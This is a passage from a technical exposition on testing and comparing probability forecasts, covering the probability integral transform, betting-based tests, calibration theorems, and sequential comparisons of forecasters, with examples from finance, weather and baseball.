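where *Fᵢ* is the cumulative distribution function of the forecast. This is the probability integral transform. If the forecast is *N*(2, 1) and the outcome is 4, *u* is 0.977. Rosenblatt showed in 1952 that if the outcomes really follow the forecasts, and these are continuous, the *u*s are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. This is because an outcome has a 10 percent chance of falling below its own forecast's tenth percentile, whatever happened before, and likewise for every other percentile. The judge can therefore pool forecasts with completely different shapes.

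Forecasts that are too narrow push the *u*s toward 0 and 1. If a normal forecast has the right mean but half the true standard deviation, 41 percent of the *u*s, instead of 10 percent, fall below 0.05 or above 0.95. If the forecast's standard deviation is twice the true one, only 0.1 percent do.

The *u*s must also be independent. Someone who forecasts each day's temperature with the distribution for the whole year will get uniform *u*s over several years, but nearly all the summer values will be high and nearly all the winter values low. This pattern would show up in a plot of the *u*s in time order, but not in a histogram.

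### Checking a bank's risk estimates

Davis applies these ideas to value at risk, a threshold that banks compute for the losses on a portfolio. At the 95 percent level, the loss should exceed the threshold 5 percent of the time. Such an exceedance occurs whenever the transform *u* is above 0.95. If the forecasts are right, exceedances behave like independent tosses of a coin with a 5 percent chance of heads, even if the market's behaviour changes from week to week. Davis proves that this requires only continuous distributions, which is useful in finance because few people there would trust a stronger assumption.

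He tries it on weekly returns of the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. His simple algorithm forecasts the return that the index should exceed one week in ten. It takes the second-largest of the latest 20 returns, then raises this threshold if returns have exceeded the forecasts too often so far and lowers it if they have done so too rarely. From week 500 on, the cumulative share of weeks in which the return exceeded the forecast stayed between 9.67 and 10.33 percent, including during the financial crisis of 2007–09.

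That is better than a perfect forecaster could expect. If exceedances were independent, the rate at week 500 would have a standard deviation of 1.34 percentage points (the paper prints 1.84, apparently by mistake). Because the algorithm keeps correcting its average, a good average is weak evidence that it can predict the next week. The frequency of two exceedances in a row is more impressive, since over all 1,500 weeks it was 1.00 percent, exactly the rate expected under independence.

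Davis himself gives a "nonsense" forecaster that passes the overall test at the 95 percent level. It announces an absurdly high threshold on 95 days out of 100 and an absurdly low one on the other five, so the exceedance rate is almost exactly 5 percent. If a random number generator picks the low days, the exceedances are also independent. But under a scoring rule suited to thresholds, Davis's algorithm consistently scored better than a nonsense forecaster on moving windows of 500 weeks.

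Some risk estimates are hard to check. Regulators use levels such as 99.5 percent, at which weekly losses would exceed the threshold only about once every four years. Expected shortfall, the average loss when the threshold is exceeded, depends on the largest losses. If losses beyond the threshold follow a power law with index κ, expected shortfall is κ/(κ − 1) times the value at risk. This ratio is 1.74 for κ = 2.35, Davis's estimate for the FTSE 100, but 3 for κ = 1.5. No finite record can establish κ for losses larger than any yet seen.

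### Betting against the forecasts

A probability forecast can also serve as a price. In Dawid and Vovk's game, the forecaster sells tickets that pay 1 unit if it rains, at a price of *pᵢ* each. A sceptic starts with 1 unit, hears the forecast, and buys *Hᵢ* tickets, where a negative number means selling them. The sceptic's capital then changes to

$$K_i = K_{i-1} + H_i(x_i - p_i).$$

The sceptic may never risk going into debt. Otherwise anyone could win in the end by borrowing to double the stake after each loss.

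If the forecasts are right, every bet is fair and the sceptic's expected capital stays at 1. Probabilists call a process whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale, and one that starts at 1 and can't go negative is a test martingale. Dawid and Vovk coined "farthingale" for the version that takes each expectation from the issued forecast and so needs no joint distribution. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the sceptic's luck:

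$$P(\text{capital ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

If the forecasts are right, a sceptic who bets against them has at most a 5 percent chance of turning 1 unit into 20.

Now suppose the sceptic thinks the probability of rain is *q*. One natural bet is to buy

$$H = K\,\frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}$$

tickets. This multiplies the capital by *q*/*p* if it rains and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Over the whole record, the capital becomes the product of these factors, which is the likelihood ratio of the sceptic's probabilities to the forecaster's. Dawid and Vovk note that the reverse also holds, so any strategy that keeps the capital positive is equivalent to some sequence of rival forecasts. You can't bet against a forecast without implicitly offering another one.

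With 100 forecasts of 0.7 and 60 wet days, a sceptic who always uses *q* = 0.6 ends with

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.7}\right)^{60}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.3}\right)^{40} = 9.6 \text{ units}.$$

That is well short of 20, although the *Z* test would have rejected the forecasts at the 5 percent level. Even 9.6 overstates the sceptic's success, since 0.6 is the best constant *q* in hindsight. Dixit and Martin (2024), in *Anytime valid and asymptotically efficient inference driven by predictive recursion*, point out that a ratio with a maximised likelihood in the numerator lacks the required guarantee. The sceptic would have had to choose 0.6 beforehand. A sceptic who instead learned the frequency of rain by Laplace's rule would end with only 1.17 units, because learning it uses up nearly all the winnings. But this loss grows slowly, and after 600 wet days in 1,000 the same sceptic would have about 250 million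 units.

This test is less sensitive, but it lets the judge look at the results at any time. Someone who recalculates *Z* daily and stops as soon as it passes 1.96 in either direction will eventually reject even a perfect forecaster, provided the total forecast variance keeps growing. The threshold of 20 remains valid however the judge decides when to stop, because Ville's inequality covers every stopping time. Statisticians have extended the idea to comparisons of forecasters, using what they call e-processes.

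Betting can also detect faults that calibration misses. Vovk and Shen, in *Prequential Randomness*, recall that Dawid's first definition of good forecasts relied on choosing subsequences, an idea from Richard von Mises that Ville had shown to be inadequate. A sequence can have the right frequency on all the chosen subsequences and still violate other laws of probability. For example, its running share of heads might approach one half without ever dropping below it, which a fair coin would not do. A sceptic can get rich by betting on that pattern. Dawid had also sketched a betting version of his definition in 1985, which Vovk and Shen worked out in detail.

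A sceptic testing for several faults can divide the initial unit of capital among several strategies. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, show that the combined capital grows without limit whenever the capital of any one strategy does. If the unit is split equally among a hundred strategies, the successful one starts with only a hundredth of a unit, so the evidence takes longer to build up.

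### When calibrated forecasters must agree

Dawid (1985) proved in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that if two computable sequences of forecasts for the same outcomes both pass the calibration test on every subsequence that a computer program could select, the two sequences must converge to each other.

The main idea of the proof is to compare the two forecasters on days when they disagree. Suppose the forecast *pᵢ* exceeds the forecast *qᵢ* by more than 0.1 on infinitely many days. A program can compute both forecasts before the outcome, so it can select those days. If both forecasters were calibrated, the average outcome on those days would approach both the average of the *p*s and the average of the *q*s. But these averages differ by more than 0.1, so at least one forecaster must be miscalibrated. The same argument rules out a persistent gap of any other size, in either direction.

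Dawid concluded that the agreed values can count as the correct, objective probabilities for that particular sequence of outcomes, even though he doubts that there is any "data generating process". The probabilities come from the record and the tests, so nobody has to imagine repeating the same day many times.

These probabilities are objective only relative to the information used, however. A forecaster with satellite images can justifiably give different probabilities from one who sees only past rainfall, and each must be tested on days selected using the information that forecaster had. The theorem also applies only in the limit, so it doesn't determine how far apart two forecasters may be after ten years. Nor does it guarantee that, for a given sequence, there is a computable forecaster that passes all the tests.

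### Calibrated forecasts that carry no information

Foster and Hart (2023) give a simple example of what calibration can miss. Suppose wet and dry days alternate. One forecaster announces a 100 percent chance of rain for each wet day and 0 percent for each dry day, while another always announces 50 percent. Both are calibrated, but their average Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part, which measures how far each announced probability is from the frequency of rain on the days it was announced, and a part that measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. The second forecaster's entire 0.25 comes from this variation in outcomes.

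If it rains only on odd-numbered days, a constant forecast of 50 percent is calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated on the odd-numbered days. Dawid's full criterion also tests calibration on subsequences like this one, so it rejects the uninformative forecaster. A sceptic who notices the pattern can stake everything each day at the forecaster's odds and turn 1 unit into 1,024 in ten days. A real judge has to think of the relevant subsequence, which is easy for strict alternation and much harder for a complicated pattern in a short record. A judge who uses a proper score doesn't have to guess the pattern, but does need a better forecaster for comparison.

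### No fixed rule works on every sequence

In 1982, Dawid thought it "doubtful although not impossible" that a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that it is impossible. For any deterministic forecasting rule, Oakes made the probability of rain depend on the forecast and always differ from it. A forecast of 0.3 leads to rain with probability 0.8, and a forecast of 0.7 leads to rain with probability 0.3. If the rule keeps forecasting 0.3, it will rain on about 80 percent of those days.

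Dawid found an even simpler adversary, which makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 1/2 and keeps it dry otherwise. Against Laplace's rule, this produces an odd result:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Outcome | dry | wet | dry | wet | dry | wet |

The weather alternates perfectly between dry and rainy days, and anyone who knew the forecaster's rule could predict it. Laplace's rule is calibrated overall, since its forecasts approach 1/2 and it rains on half the days. But it rains on every day except those with a forecast of exactly 1/2.

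This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem that coherent forecasters must be certain of their own calibration, because the forecaster behind Laplace's rule gives this endless alternation a probability of zero, and is wrong. Vovk and Shafer report that Oakes, Dawid and Mark Schervish concluded that there are many sequences no computable theory can predict, even probabilistically. Dawid's objective probabilities may not exist for those sequences.

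How much this matters depends on what one is forecasting. The weather doesn't react to forecasts, so in weather forecasting the adversary is mostly a theoretical worst case. A financial market or an electorate might react, though hardly as precisely as the adversary does.

### Calibrated without any knowledge

Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who may randomise can be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, even without knowing anything about the weather. This result is more troubling for anyone who treats calibration as a sign of skill.

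A single round against Dawid's adversary shows how this works. Suppose a sceptic buys one ticket on rain if the forecast is below 1/2 and sells one otherwise. If the forecaster announces 0.49 and Nature sends rain, the sceptic gains 0.51. But suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, and Nature has to act before seeing the result. The sceptic's expected gain is then

$$\tfrac12(x - 0.49) + \tfrac12(0.51 - x) = 0.01,$$

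whether it rains (*x* = 1) or not (*x* = 0). By choosing two forecasts even closer to 1/2, the forecaster can make this as small as desired.

Vovk and Shafer extend the argument to any betting test. If the forecaster knew Nature's probability of that day's rain, he could keep the sceptic's expected gain at zero by announcing it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that some way of choosing the forecast at random does almost as well without that knowledge. The forecaster can therefore pass any given set of tests, provided the sceptic reveals before each forecast how the bet will depend on it.

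Because of that condition, a sceptic who has private information or keeps the strategy secret can still expose an ignorant forecaster. A judge who wants an informative test should therefore keep some of the tests secret from the forecaster.

The guarantee also takes time to become useful. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) proved that the best general rate for the error of randomised forecasts against an adversary is proportional to 1/√*T* after *T* forecasts, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many forecasts. They propose forecasting narrow probability intervals instead of randomising. *Self-calibrating Probability Forecasting* takes a similar approach for independent observations from one distribution. It shows that no algorithm issuing single probabilities is automatically calibrated by its definition, but some algorithms issuing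 sets of probabilities are.

Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, avoids randomising in another way. Dawid's adversary depends on a sudden jump at 1/2, and no real instrument or computer can always tell a number just below 1/2 from 1/2 itself. Suppose instead that the sceptic's bet must change continuously with the forecast. If the bet is positive for some forecasts and negative for others, it is zero for some forecast in between, and the forecaster can announce that one. If the bet is positive for every forecast, the forecaster announces 1, and if it is negative for every forecast, 0. With these choices, the sceptic's capital never grows.

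Vovk admits that this can work too well. Under the overall calibration test alone, the forecaster can start with 1/2 and then repeat the last outcome as a forecast of 0 or 1. The total error is then never more than 1/2, while on 100 tosses of a fair coin the true probabilities typically give an error of about 5. Yet this forecaster's average Brier score on the coin is about 0.5, twice that of someone who always forecasts 1/2. A sceptic who could bet freely could also take a million free tickets whenever the forecast is 0, and would win as soon as one of those tosses came up heads.

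Vovk requires more than overall calibration. His algorithm chooses each forecast so that past errors roughly cancel on days that resemble today, both in the forecast and in circumstances such as humidity. He proves that decisions based on these forecasts lose little more on average, in the long run, than those of any reasonably smooth rule that uses the same information. This seems the best answer to Foster and Vohra, because it shows that passing a demanding enough set of tests brings practical benefits, even if the forecaster began with no knowledge.

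Vovk and Shafer also accept part of the objection. They suggest calling such forecasts "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future", since the method succeeds whatever happens next. They think the claim that some completely unknown probability distribution governs a sequence has very little content. The data can, however, refute a distribution that someone specifies in full before seeing them.

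Vovk also warns about forecasters whose decisions influence the outcomes. Suppose a decision maker chooses 0 or 1 each day, and Nature always copies the choice. The loss is 1 if both are 0, 0 if both are 1, and 2 if they differ. A decision maker convinced that Nature will always choose 0 will also choose 0, be right every day, and lose 1 unit each time. These forecasts would pass any test against the record, but choosing 1 would have brought no loss.

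## Comparing forecasters and deciding whether a difference is real

The Washington Nationals won baseball's 2019 World Series by four games to three. Before each game, the website FiveThirtyEight published a probability that they would win, and betting odds from Las Vegas implied another. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, list both sets of forecasts, from which we can work out the Brier scores:

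| Game | Nationals | FiveThirtyEight | Vegas | Difference in Brier score | Running difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | won | 37.9% | 34.9% | −0.038 | −0.038 |
| 2 | won | 41.0% | 37.7% | −0.040 | −0.078 |
| 3 | lost | 52.7% | 41.0% | +0.110 | +0.031 |
| 4 | lost | 58.7% | 50.7% | +0.088 | +0.119 |
| 5 | lost | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.026 | +0.145 |
| 6 | won | 40.5% | 37.4% | −0.038 | +0.107 |
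| 7 | won | 48.5% | 43.1% | −0.059 | +0.048 |

Each difference is FiveThirtyEight's loss minus Vegas's, so positive numbers favour Vegas. Vegas finishes 0.048 ahead, but seven games are far too few to conclude anything. Choe and Ramdas also made up a Nationals fan who gives the team a 60 to 80 percent chance in every game. The fan's total loss is 1.92, lower than Vegas's 2.07 and FiveThirtyEight's 2.11. Always forecasting 50 percent would have beaten all three, with a loss of 1.75.

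### Reading the running difference

For two forecasters issuing *Pᵢ* and *Qᵢ*, the running difference is

$$D_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad d_i = S(P_i, x_i) - S(Q_i, x_i).$$

On a plot of *Dₙ* against time, the height of the curve is *Q*'s total lead so far. Its slope over any stretch is *Q*'s average advantage during that stretch, whatever happened before. In the earlier novel example, the slope changed sign at about 100,000 characters, but the totals only became equal at about 310,000. A sudden jump comes from a single outcome on which the two forecasts differed sharply.

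With log loss, *Dₙ* is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and for two Bayesian forecasters it is the log Bayes factor. Geweke (1994), in *Bayesian Comparison of Econometric Models*, used the step-by-step decomposition to compute posterior odds and argued for examining the predictive odds ratios themselves. Geweke and Amisano (2010), in *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns*, compared five models of daily S&P 500 share index returns from 1976 to 2005 in this way. They also checked each model separately with the probability integral transform. Each method revealed strengths and weaknesses that the other did not, so the model that scores best in the comparison can still have visibly wrong forecasts.

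It matters a lot which days produce the lead. Suppose one forecaster gives every day's percentage return the distribution *N*(0, 1), and another gives it *N*(0, 4). On a calm day with a return of 0.5, the narrow forecast gains 0.60 nats on the wide one. On a day when the index falls 5 percent, it loses 8.7 nats, more than two weeks of calm-day gains. On 19 October 1987, when the index fell by about 20 percent, it would have lost 149 nats, or about a year of calm-day gains. The plot shows whether a forecaster was slightly better every day or much better once, which can't be seen from the final total.

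In *Minnesota BART*, Lima, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) follow Geweke and Amisano in comparing models by cumulative log scores. The models predict US economic series by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. In one version, the prior makes recent values more likely to matter than older ones, an idea borrowed from the "Minnesota" prior for linear models. They trained the models on 22 quarterly series from 1965 to 2004, re-estimated them as each later quarter arrived, and added up the scores over the 56 quarters ending in late 2019.

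The Minnesota version beat the standard tree model at every horizon when judged on all the variables jointly. It also gave the best probability forecasts of GDP growth, although its point forecasts of GDP were less impressive. The standard version was better for inflation at all but the shortest horizon. Lima and colleagues break these results down by variable and horizon, not by period. The 56 quarters include the financial crisis of 2008–09, so it would be useful to know how much of each lead came from those quarters.

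### Diebold–Mariano and Giacomini–White

Economists usually test a difference in scores with a method that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It divides the average difference, *d̄*, by its estimated standard error:

$$z = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar d}{\hat\sigma}.$$

If the two forecasters have the same expected loss, *z* is approximately standard normal for large *n*. The variance σ̂² has to account for correlations between differences at different times. Suppose 400 differences have an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If they are uncorrelated, *z* is 2.0, just significant at the 5 percent level. If each has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, and the correlation halves with every further step, σ̂² is three times as large and *z* falls to 1.15.

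The test assumes that the differences are stationary, meaning that their average, spread and correlations with one another stay the same over time. Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, object that this assumption fails when the forecasters estimate their models. A forecaster who is still learning gets better over time, and one with more parameters to learn usually improves for longer.

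Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White addressed this in 2006 by comparing forecasting methods instead of models. A method includes the model, the way the forecaster estimates it, and the data used for each estimate. In the earlier example, the true mean is 0.05 and the variance is 1. A forecaster who estimates the mean from the latest 100 observations loses on average 0.005 nats more per forecast than someone who knows it. One who always assumes a mean of zero loses only 0.00125 nats more. At this window length, the zero-mean model therefore gives the better method, even though it is false and the model with a free mean is true. More data won't change this, because each estimate still uses only 100 observations.

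The null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero at every step, given what the forecasters knew at the time. An analyst can therefore test whether one method does better under conditions recognisable in advance, such as high unemployment. The test doesn't need stationarity, but it restricts the methods to an estimation window of limited length and assumes that observations far apart in time are nearly independent.

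Exact equality is an odd hypothesis in either test. Frazier and Poskitt cite Zhu and Timmermann's suggestion that it is unlikely ever to hold in realistic settings. If that is right, a significant result mainly means that there were enough data to see which forecaster was ahead, and the size of the difference matters more.

### What repeated checking does

Both tests also require the analyst to fix the number of forecasts in advance. People who follow a forecasting contest rarely do this, and repeated checking makes false alarms more likely, as it did with the *Z* test of a single forecaster. If two forecasters are equally good and an analyst applies a 5 percent test five times, at equal intervals as the data come in, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. With ten checks, it is about 19 percent.

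A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each time *t*, that with 95 percent probability are all correct at once. Choe and Ramdas construct one for the average expected difference

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} E_{i-1}[d_i],$$

where *Eᵢ*₋₁ is the expectation given everything that came before outcome *i*, including both forecasts. Nobody observes Δ*ₜ*, but *Dₜ*/*t* estimates it. The interval is

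$$\frac{D_t}{t} \pm \frac{u(V_t)}{t}, \qquad V_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(d_i - \frac{D_{i-1}}{i-1}\right)^2,$$

with the subtracted average set to zero for the first forecast. *Vₜ* measures how much the differences have varied so far, so the interval narrows faster when the forecasters' scores differ by a steady amount.

The function *u* comes from a process like the sceptic's capital in the betting tests of a single forecaster. Suppose no difference can exceed *c*/2 in size. For the Brier score, *c* is 2. For any λ between 0 and 1/*c*, let

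$$L_t(\lambda) = \exp\left\{\lambda\,(D_t - t\Delta_t) - \psi(\lambda)V_t\right\}, \qquad \psi(\lambda) = \frac{-\ln(1 - c\lambda) - c\lambda}{c^2}.$$

Subtracting ψ(λ)*Vₜ* ensures that the expected next value of *L* never exceeds its current value. By Ville's inequality, *L* therefore has at most a 2.5 percent chance of ever reaching 40. Solving *L* < 40 for Δ*ₜ* gives one end of the interval, and repeating the argument with the signs reversed gives the other. Choe and Ramdas average *L* over many values of λ, which keeps the interval reasonably narrow at both small and large sample sizes.

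The method assumes bounded differences but not stationarity or independence. The forecasters may use any information, and the outcome's probability may even depend on their forecasts. Choe and Ramdas describe the setup as prequential.

Choe and Ramdas's intervals are wider than ordinary ones. For normal differences with known variance, a simpler version of their method gives an interval that extends about 3.0 standard errors on each side even at the sample size where it is most efficient, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. In a simulation with 10,000 outcomes and abrupt changes, Choe and Ramdas found that ordinary intervals missed the true average at some point far more often than 5 percent of the time, while their own intervals never missed it.

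Replacing the unknown Δ*ₜ* in *L* with zero gives

$$E_t(\lambda) = \exp\{\lambda D_t - \psi(\lambda)V_t\}.$$

If *P*'s average expected loss has never been above *Q*'s, then *Eₜ* is never larger than *Lₜ*, so the expected value of *Eₜ* is at most 1 no matter when the analyst stops. Statisticians call such a process an e-process. A large value is evidence that *Q* has been better on average, and a value of 40 corresponds to a 95 percent interval that just excludes zero.

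Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel had built e-processes for a stricter hypothesis, that one forecaster is at least as good as the other at every step. Rejecting it doesn't show that the other forecaster is better overall. If *P* is much worse than *Q* from Monday to Saturday but slightly better on Sundays, a powerful enough test will reject the hypothesis that *Q* is at least as good at every step, even though *Q* is the better choice overall.

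This distinction affected a comparison of rain forecasts for four European airports between 2007 and 2017. At Frankfurt, Henzi and Ziegel's method gave strong evidence that isotonic regression had beaten a simple logistic regression at some point, but Choe and Ramdas found too little evidence that it was better on average. At Brussels, they found isotonic regression ahead as early as 2012. The evidence was insufficient from late 2012 to late 2015, then sufficient again from 2016. Its lead must have stalled or shrunk during the gap, or at least grown too slowly to be distinguished from chance variation. A single test at the end of 2017 would not have revealed this gap.

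### Ten seasons of baseball

Choe and Ramdas used their method to compare FiveThirtyEight with Vegas on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. They converted Vegas's closing odds for each game into probabilities. FiveThirtyEight's average Brier score was about 0.0016 higher (worse), with a 95 percent interval from 0.00062 to 0.00265. The e-value against the hypothesis that FiveThirtyEight was at least as good as Vegas throughout was 2,979. The interval first excluded zero around the 10,000th game, about four seasons in, and stayed above zero for most of the remaining games.

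The evidence is strong, but the difference is small. If one forecaster always gave the true probability, another would have to be wrong by about 4 percentage points every time to lose 0.0016 on average. The comparison with simpler forecasters helps to put this in perspective:

| Forecaster | Estimated average Brier score above Vegas | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.0016 | 0.0006 to 0.0027 |
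| Each team's winning record, with Laplace-style smoothing | 0.0079 | 0.0060 to 0.0098 |
| Always 50 percent | 0.0091 | 0.0071 to 0.0112 |
| Defensive forecasting | 0.0115 | 0.0091 to 0.0139 |

Always forecasting 50 percent scores exactly 0.25, and Vegas scored about 0.241. FiveThirtyEight improved on the 50 percent forecast by roughly four-fifths as much as Vegas did. The defensive forecaster, which used only results from the current season, did worse than the 50 percent forecast, even though Vovk and his colleagues designed the method to produce calibrated forecasts.

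Vegas may have won partly because closing odds can reflect news up to the start of a game. That would still count as better forecasting, but it wouldn't show that bookmakers make better use of the same information.

### A sequential test for choosing a method

Frazier and Poskitt's sequential test starts from a benchmark method and a rival. Let *Dₙ* be the benchmark's cumulative loss minus the rival's, and choose a positive constant ω. Their statistic uses

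$$C_n = e^{\omega D_n}.$$

With log loss and ω = 1, this is the likelihood ratio of the rival to the benchmark. For other scores, it is just a convenient way to turn a lead into a positive number. The benchmark hypothesis is that, at every step, the expected value of exp(*dᵢ*) given the past is at most 1.

To use the whole record, they sort the *N* values of *C* from smallest to largest, multiply the *j*th by *j*/*N*, and average the results. They prove in their first theorem that, if the benchmark hypothesis holds, the probability that this average reaches 1/π is at most π, for any π between 0 and 1. This is because each *C* has an expected value of at most 1, and the weights can only reduce the average. By their second theorem, if the rival has a lower average loss in the long run, the probability of reaching the threshold approaches 1 as the data accumulate.

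They compared this test with Diebold–Mariano on 1,000 simulated data sets for each case. Their test used the last 100 forecasts, with a false-choice rate of at most 11 percent, while Diebold–Mariano used all 500 forecasts at a nominal level of 10 percent. Their formula gives a threshold of 9 for the 11 percent rate, but they print 11.11. The table shows how often each test chose the rival.

| Benchmark against rival | Score | Benchmark better: sequential | Benchmark better: Diebold–Mariano | Rival better: sequential | Rival better: Diebold–Mariano |
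|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk against autoregression | Squared error | 1.0% | 0.3% | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Random walk against autoregression | Log | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Two nearly equivalent time-series models | Squared error | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Two nearly equivalent time-series models | Log | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| Equal against fitted weights for two forecasts | Squared error | 5.0% | 2.0% | 47.0% | 46.0% |

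The 95 percent against 81 percent in the first row is a real advantage, especially with a fifth of the data. Frazier and Poskitt count Diebold–Mariano's 20 percent in the fourth row as a failure because the models forecast almost equally well. This seems harsh, since the rival in that simulation is the true model and the benchmark has one unnecessary parameter, so choosing the rival is hardly a mistake.

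The bigger concern is that the benchmark hypothesis requires more than a lower average loss, which is all most people would need to call the benchmark better. Frazier and Poskitt warn that ω must lie below an unknown bound, and they average over the values 1/4, 1/2 and 1. All three are safe if their benchmark hypothesis holds. But suppose the benchmark gains 0.5 on nine days out of ten and loses 3 on the tenth. It is ahead by 0.15 a day on average, yet the expected value of exp(*dᵢ*) is 2.55, and with ω = 1, *Cₙ* has a 19 percent chance of passing 9 within two days. For squared errors, the result also depends on the units, because switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every *dᵢ* by 10,000. Diebold–Mariano's *z* stays the same. Choe and Ramdas's test is easier to interpret because its hypothesis is about the average difference itself.

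### When log loss and the Brier score disagree

All these methods take the scoring rule as given. Suppose two forecasters predict 20 matches and agree on the favourite in each. The bold forecaster gives each favourite a 99.9 percent chance of winning, and the cautious one gives it 80 percent. The favourites win 19 of the matches.

| | Bold: Brier | Cautious: Brier | Bold: log loss | Cautious: log loss |
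|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 wins by the favourite | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 4.24 |
| 1 upset | 1.00 | 0.64 | 6.91 | 1.61 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.40 | 6.93 | 5.85 |

The bold forecaster wins on the Brier score and loses on log loss, entirely because of the upset.

To choose between the rules, it helps to consider who will use the forecasts. Suppose an event would do damage of 1 and protection against it costs *c*. A sensible user buys protection if the forecast probability *p* is above *c*. If the event happens and the user had no protection, the avoidable loss is 1 − *c*. If the user bought protection and nothing happened, it is *c*. Averaging over users whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives

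$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} \quad \text{or} \quad \int_0^p c\,dc = \frac{p^2}{2},$$

depending on whether the event happens. These are half the Brier score. If we instead weight the users by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), the same integrals give −ln *p* and −ln(1 − *p*), which is log loss. So the Brier score suits a public with all sorts of costs, while log loss puts much more weight on people for whom protection is very cheap or very expensive relative to the damage. An engineer who could prevent a dam failure cheaply needs to know whether its probability is 0.001 or 0.2, and log loss is the better guide for someone in that position.

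Log loss also adds up to a likelihood and matches the winnings in a betting test. Its supporters can fairly argue that a forecaster who nearly rules something out should be penalized heavily when it happens. The argument for the Brier score is that a single typing error can't ruin a good record. Its bounded losses also meet the condition for Choe and Ramdas's finite-sample guarantee. Log loss doesn't meet that condition. Cutting off probabilities below some small value restores the guarantee, but the rule is then no longer proper. For yes-or-no events, Choe and Ramdas offer another solution, which is to divide each difference in log score by the most the forecaster could have gained on that event.

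In the baseball study, Vegas beat all four rivals by this measure too. The rules rarely disagree about such forecasts because most of the probabilities are fairly close to 50 percent, where a small error adds about twice as much to expected log loss as to expected Brier score, whether the forecast is too high or too low. An analyst should choose the rule before seeing the scores, since trying several and reporting the most favourable is another form of repeated checking. If a second rule reverses the ranking, the analyst can usually find the outcomes responsible by comparing the two running differences.

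### Comparing models that have no likelihood

When a procedure weights its parameters by a loss other than log loss, the factor that rescales the weights to sum to one is no longer evidence for or against the model. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* proves that adding constants to the losses can give the ratio of two such factors any positive value without changing either procedure's weights. These constants may depend on the data.

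This can happen by accident with the empirical likelihood method, where two standard ways of writing the loss differ by *n* ln *n*. With 100 observations and the usual scale, an analyst who used a different one for each model would shift the comparison by 460 nats. Subtracting each model's smallest achievable loss removes the ambiguity, but it also removes the information about how well each model's best version fits, so the ratio compares little more than the models' complexity.

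Sequential scores avoid the problem because the added constants don't affect them. The analyst has to attach a predictive distribution to each parameter value. The ranking still depends on the scoring rule, but that rule is explicit and the same for all the models.

### Winning without being true

Suppose there is a true distribution *Rᵢ* for each outcome. Under log loss, the expected difference is

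$$E_{i-1}[d_i] = K(R_i, P_i) - K(R_i, Q_i),$$

where *K*(*R*, *P*) is the extra expected loss from forecasting *P* when *R* is right. A forecaster who is better on average is therefore closer to the truth in this particular sense, on the occasions that arose. It may still be far away.

For example, suppose two forecasters predict tosses of a fair coin, one always giving heads 60 percent and the other 30 percent. The first outscores the second by an average of 0.067 nats per toss. After 100 tosses, someone who started with equal weights on the two would typically favour the first by about 800 to one. But a mixture with two-thirds of the weight on the first and one-third on the second gives heads exactly 50 percent, which is better than either forecast because their errors are in opposite directions and cancel.

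Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, study such mixtures and choose the weights by the log score of the combined forecast. *Improving asset price prediction when all models are false* applied the idea to daily share returns from 1992 to early 2010, setting the weights with past data only. On average, the pool gave the observed returns a probability 1.47 percent higher than the best existing model did. Over roughly 4,600 trading days, this adds up to a lead of about 67 nats. If the best single model had been true, a pool chosen in advance would have had no realistic chance of such a lead.

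Losing decisively is more informative than winning. Under log loss, a forecaster using the true probabilities is very unlikely to fall far behind a rival chosen in advance, so a large deficit is good evidence that the loser's forecasts were wrong. The loser's model may still be correct but have had too little data to estimate its parameters well, as in the example with a window of 100 observations.

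Choe and Ramdas also distinguish between claiming that a forecaster has done better and claiming that it will do better. Their method supports only the first claim, because it doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. Someone choosing a forecaster for next season has to make that assumption, and a statistic over a recent window may then be more relevant than the ten-year average. For baseball the assumption seems fairly safe, since bookmakers have a strong incentive to keep their odds accurate. The bookmakers' record shows that their odds were good forecasts, but it doesn't explain why teams win, and the odds need not come from a model of baseball.

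## Data streams that change over time

People who work with data streams routinely use Dawid's sequential method. A data stream is data that keeps arriving with no fixed end, such as card payments at a bank or readings from a network of sensors. The conditions behind a stream rarely stay the same. Fraudsters change their methods and sensors wear out, so a program that predicts well in March may predict badly in June.

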